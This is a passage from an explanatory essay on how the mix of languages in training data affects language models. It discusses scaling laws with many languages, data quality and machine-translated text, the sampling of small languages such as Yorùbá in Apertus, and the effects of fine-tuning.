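Longpre and colleagues extended their formula to include the number of languages, *K*, with *D* now meaning the amount of text per language:

loss = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^β

The positive exponent means that more languages require a larger model, and the negative one means that each language needs slightly less text because it benefits from the others. To expand a model from 50 languages to 200 without making it worse in any of them, a developer would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation.

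The calculation assumes that every language gets the same amount of text and that none of it is repeated. A one-trillion-token training run split evenly among 200 languages would need 5 billion tokens in each language. For Yorùbá, that is about 190 times as much text as mC4 contains. The formula therefore fits medium-sized languages better than the smallest ones.

Foroutan and colleagues found little harm from adding languages. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them always in English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. English loss stayed at 2.678 when each language's share matched how much text it has. This is a weak test, because the languages added last have so little text that they barely change the mix. When small languages got larger shares, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and accuracy on English tests fell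 from 43.2% to 42.1%, a drop within the margin of error.

They also varied the share of English in the training data of models with 30 languages. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages fell once English exceeded about 40%. But when they kept 90 billion tokens in the other languages and added English on top, performance in those languages did not fall, even with a 60% English share. The number of tokens in the other languages therefore matters more than the percentage of English, and a high percentage is by itself a poor sign that those languages were neglected.

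### Lower loss without more facts

Most of these results are measured in loss, which changes little when a model learns rare facts. Suppose one in every thousand tokens of Yorùbá text completes a rare local fact, such as a hospital director's name. If a model learned all those facts and its loss on those tokens fell from 8 to 1, its average loss would fall by only 0.007. A small improvement in grammar that lowered the loss on every token by 0.05 would lower the average by about seven times as much.

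Text in other languages can therefore lower the loss in Yorùbá without adding Yorùbá facts. In the example with 10.5 billion effective tokens, almost two thirds come from other languages, but none of that text exposes the model to facts that appear only in the small language's own text. Gaber and colleagues found the same pattern in their small English–Arabic model, where Arabic text slightly improved predictions of English but transferred almost no facts.

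### The same content in two languages

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, measured test accuracy instead of loss and tried to separate the effects of text quality and quantity. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens. With ordinary web text, a model trained on English alone scored 56.3% on six English tests of common sense and school science, while one trained on equal parts English and French scored 53.5%. The second model was trained on half as much English, but its French text might also have been of lower quality.

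To rule out differences in content, the researchers machine-translated English text so that both languages had the same documents. They did this with mC4, which they treated as low quality, and with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages.

The bilingual model came within 1 point of the model trained on one language when it had the better text in both languages. When it had better text in one language and worse text in the other, its accuracy in English was about 2 points lower. After only 30 billion tokens, even the bilingual model with good text in both languages was 2 to 2.5 points behind.

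The original gap can't be divided into fixed shares from these figures, because the effects changed with the length of training. After long training, unequal quality reduced scores by about 2 points and the smaller amount of English by at most 1. After short training, the smaller amount alone reduced them by 2 points or more. The situation of small languages is closer to the short runs, though they have far less text than the 15 billion tokens per language used there. The conclusion that quality is a major cause of such gaps therefore applies better to French than to Yorùbá.

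Seto and colleagues also trained a text-quality filter on English examples and used it to select the best tenth of the text in another language. This improved results in French, German and Chinese. But they estimate that selecting enough text for one of their models without repetition requires a pool of about 2 trillion tokens, which no low-resource language has.

### What translated text adds

The study also compared French web pages with FineWeb-Edu pages translated from English. The table shows accuracy in French for models trained on the same English text. The mixed set combines grammar and vocabulary questions with two translated tests. The regional questions come from INCLUDE and a similar collection of exams.

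| French training text | Translated MMLU | Grammar, vocabulary and two translated tests | Regional questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama2, French web pages | 29.4% | 60.2% | 32.0% |
| FineWeb2, French web pages | 29.6% | 60.2% | 31.5% |
| FineWeb2, best tenth | 30.2% | 61.7% | 32.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu, translated from English | 31.1% | 54.5% | 29.6% |

The model trained on translated text scored highest on MMLU, which tests general and often American knowledge, but lowest on regional questions. It was also 6 to 7 points behind on the mixed set, probably mostly because of the grammar and vocabulary questions, since it did well on other translated tests. Training on translated text seems to have improved the model's general knowledge but weakened its French fluency and regional knowledge. However, the differences on MMLU and the regional questions are small, and the scores are not far above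 guessing. TransWebLLM, another model trained on machine-translated text, had a similar pattern of scores.

The result was similar for Chinese. On an exam covering subjects taught in China, models trained on good text originally written in Chinese did better than models trained on English pages translated into Chinese, even when the training data also included English. Seto and colleagues conclude that translated English text alone may not be enough.

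Yorùbá has no large native corpus that a developer could use instead of translated text. Translated text could therefore help more than it does in French, because there is so little other text to train on. But machine translation into Yorùbá is also likely to be worse, and clumsy translations could make up most of the model's training data. The French and Chinese results suggest that such a model would improve faster on questions about photosynthesis than on questions about Nigerian institutions.

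### A large model with a published mix

The developer of Apertus, a Swiss family of fully open models, published the training data, so outsiders can learn what the models were trained on. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English.

The report lists the datasets for each stage of training. For the 20 largest languages other than English, the team kept the best third of FineWeb2's documents, and later the best tenth. For the smaller languages, it did not filter for quality but kept a random third, and later a random tenth, so that their size relative to the large languages stayed the same as on the web.

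If the software drew on each dataset in proportion to its size, the 70-billion-parameter model made about 1.3 passes over the random third and one pass over the random tenth:

1.3 × 0.33 + 1.0 × 0.10 ≈ 0.5

For small languages, Apertus thus trained on only about half as many tokens as FineWeb2 contains, apart from extra sources such as Wikipedia. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over English text are nearly as good as new text, so the Apertus team could probably have used about seven times as many tokens in the smallest languages with little extra compute. If Apertus lacks a fact that appears on several Yorùbá pages in FineWeb2, scarcity may be only part of the reason, because the team's sampling could have removed most of those pages. If a fact appeared on only one page, keeping that page would probably not have been enough, because models rarely learn a fact from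 one or two exposures.

Anyone with enough computing power could test this, because the project has released its intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They could continue training two versions from the same checkpoint, one with the missing Yorùbá pages and one without, and compare how many local facts each recalls.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also report test scores for Apertus and other models. One of the tests, XCOPA, covers common sense in languages that include Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

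| Model | HellaSwag (English) | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 59.8% | 66.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5% | 66.7% |

Apertus 8B and OLMo 2 7B do about equally well in English, but Apertus is 11 points ahead on XCOPA, a multilingual test of everyday reasoning. Apertus trained on much more non-English text, which may explain the lead, but the models also differ in design and total training. The XCOPA average includes larger languages such as Italian and Chinese, and the test measures reasoning rather than factual knowledge, so the lead doesn't show that Apertus knows more facts about Peru or Haiti.

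The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, according to the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the two original models, the smaller on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion, and listed all the datasets in *Apertus 1.5*. The smaller model leads fully open models of its size on tests of knowledge and culture. Researchers can compare these models' language mixes because their training data is public, but the models differ in other ways too. Comparing Apertus 1.5 with the original doesn't isolate the effect of language either, because the new training also added images and audio.

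### Changes after pretraining

Most experiments with known language mixes stop after pretraining, but the chatbots people use are trained further, which can change the results considerably. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, fine-tuned nine pretrained models on about 500,000 instructions and answers in five European languages, some translated and some newly generated by other models. Their version of Qwen3 14B scored 15.9 points higher on multilingual tests than Alibaba's official chat version, although both had the same pretraining.

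That average covers translation, reading and safety as well as knowledge, and all five languages have plenty of text. But a difference of nearly 16 points is larger than most effects of language mix in these experiments. A gap present at the end of pretraining could shrink or grow before a model reaches users. Xu and colleagues have released a copy of Apertus 1.5 from each stage of its later training, so researchers can measure how each stage changes factual recall in a language like Yorùbá while the pretraining text stays the same.
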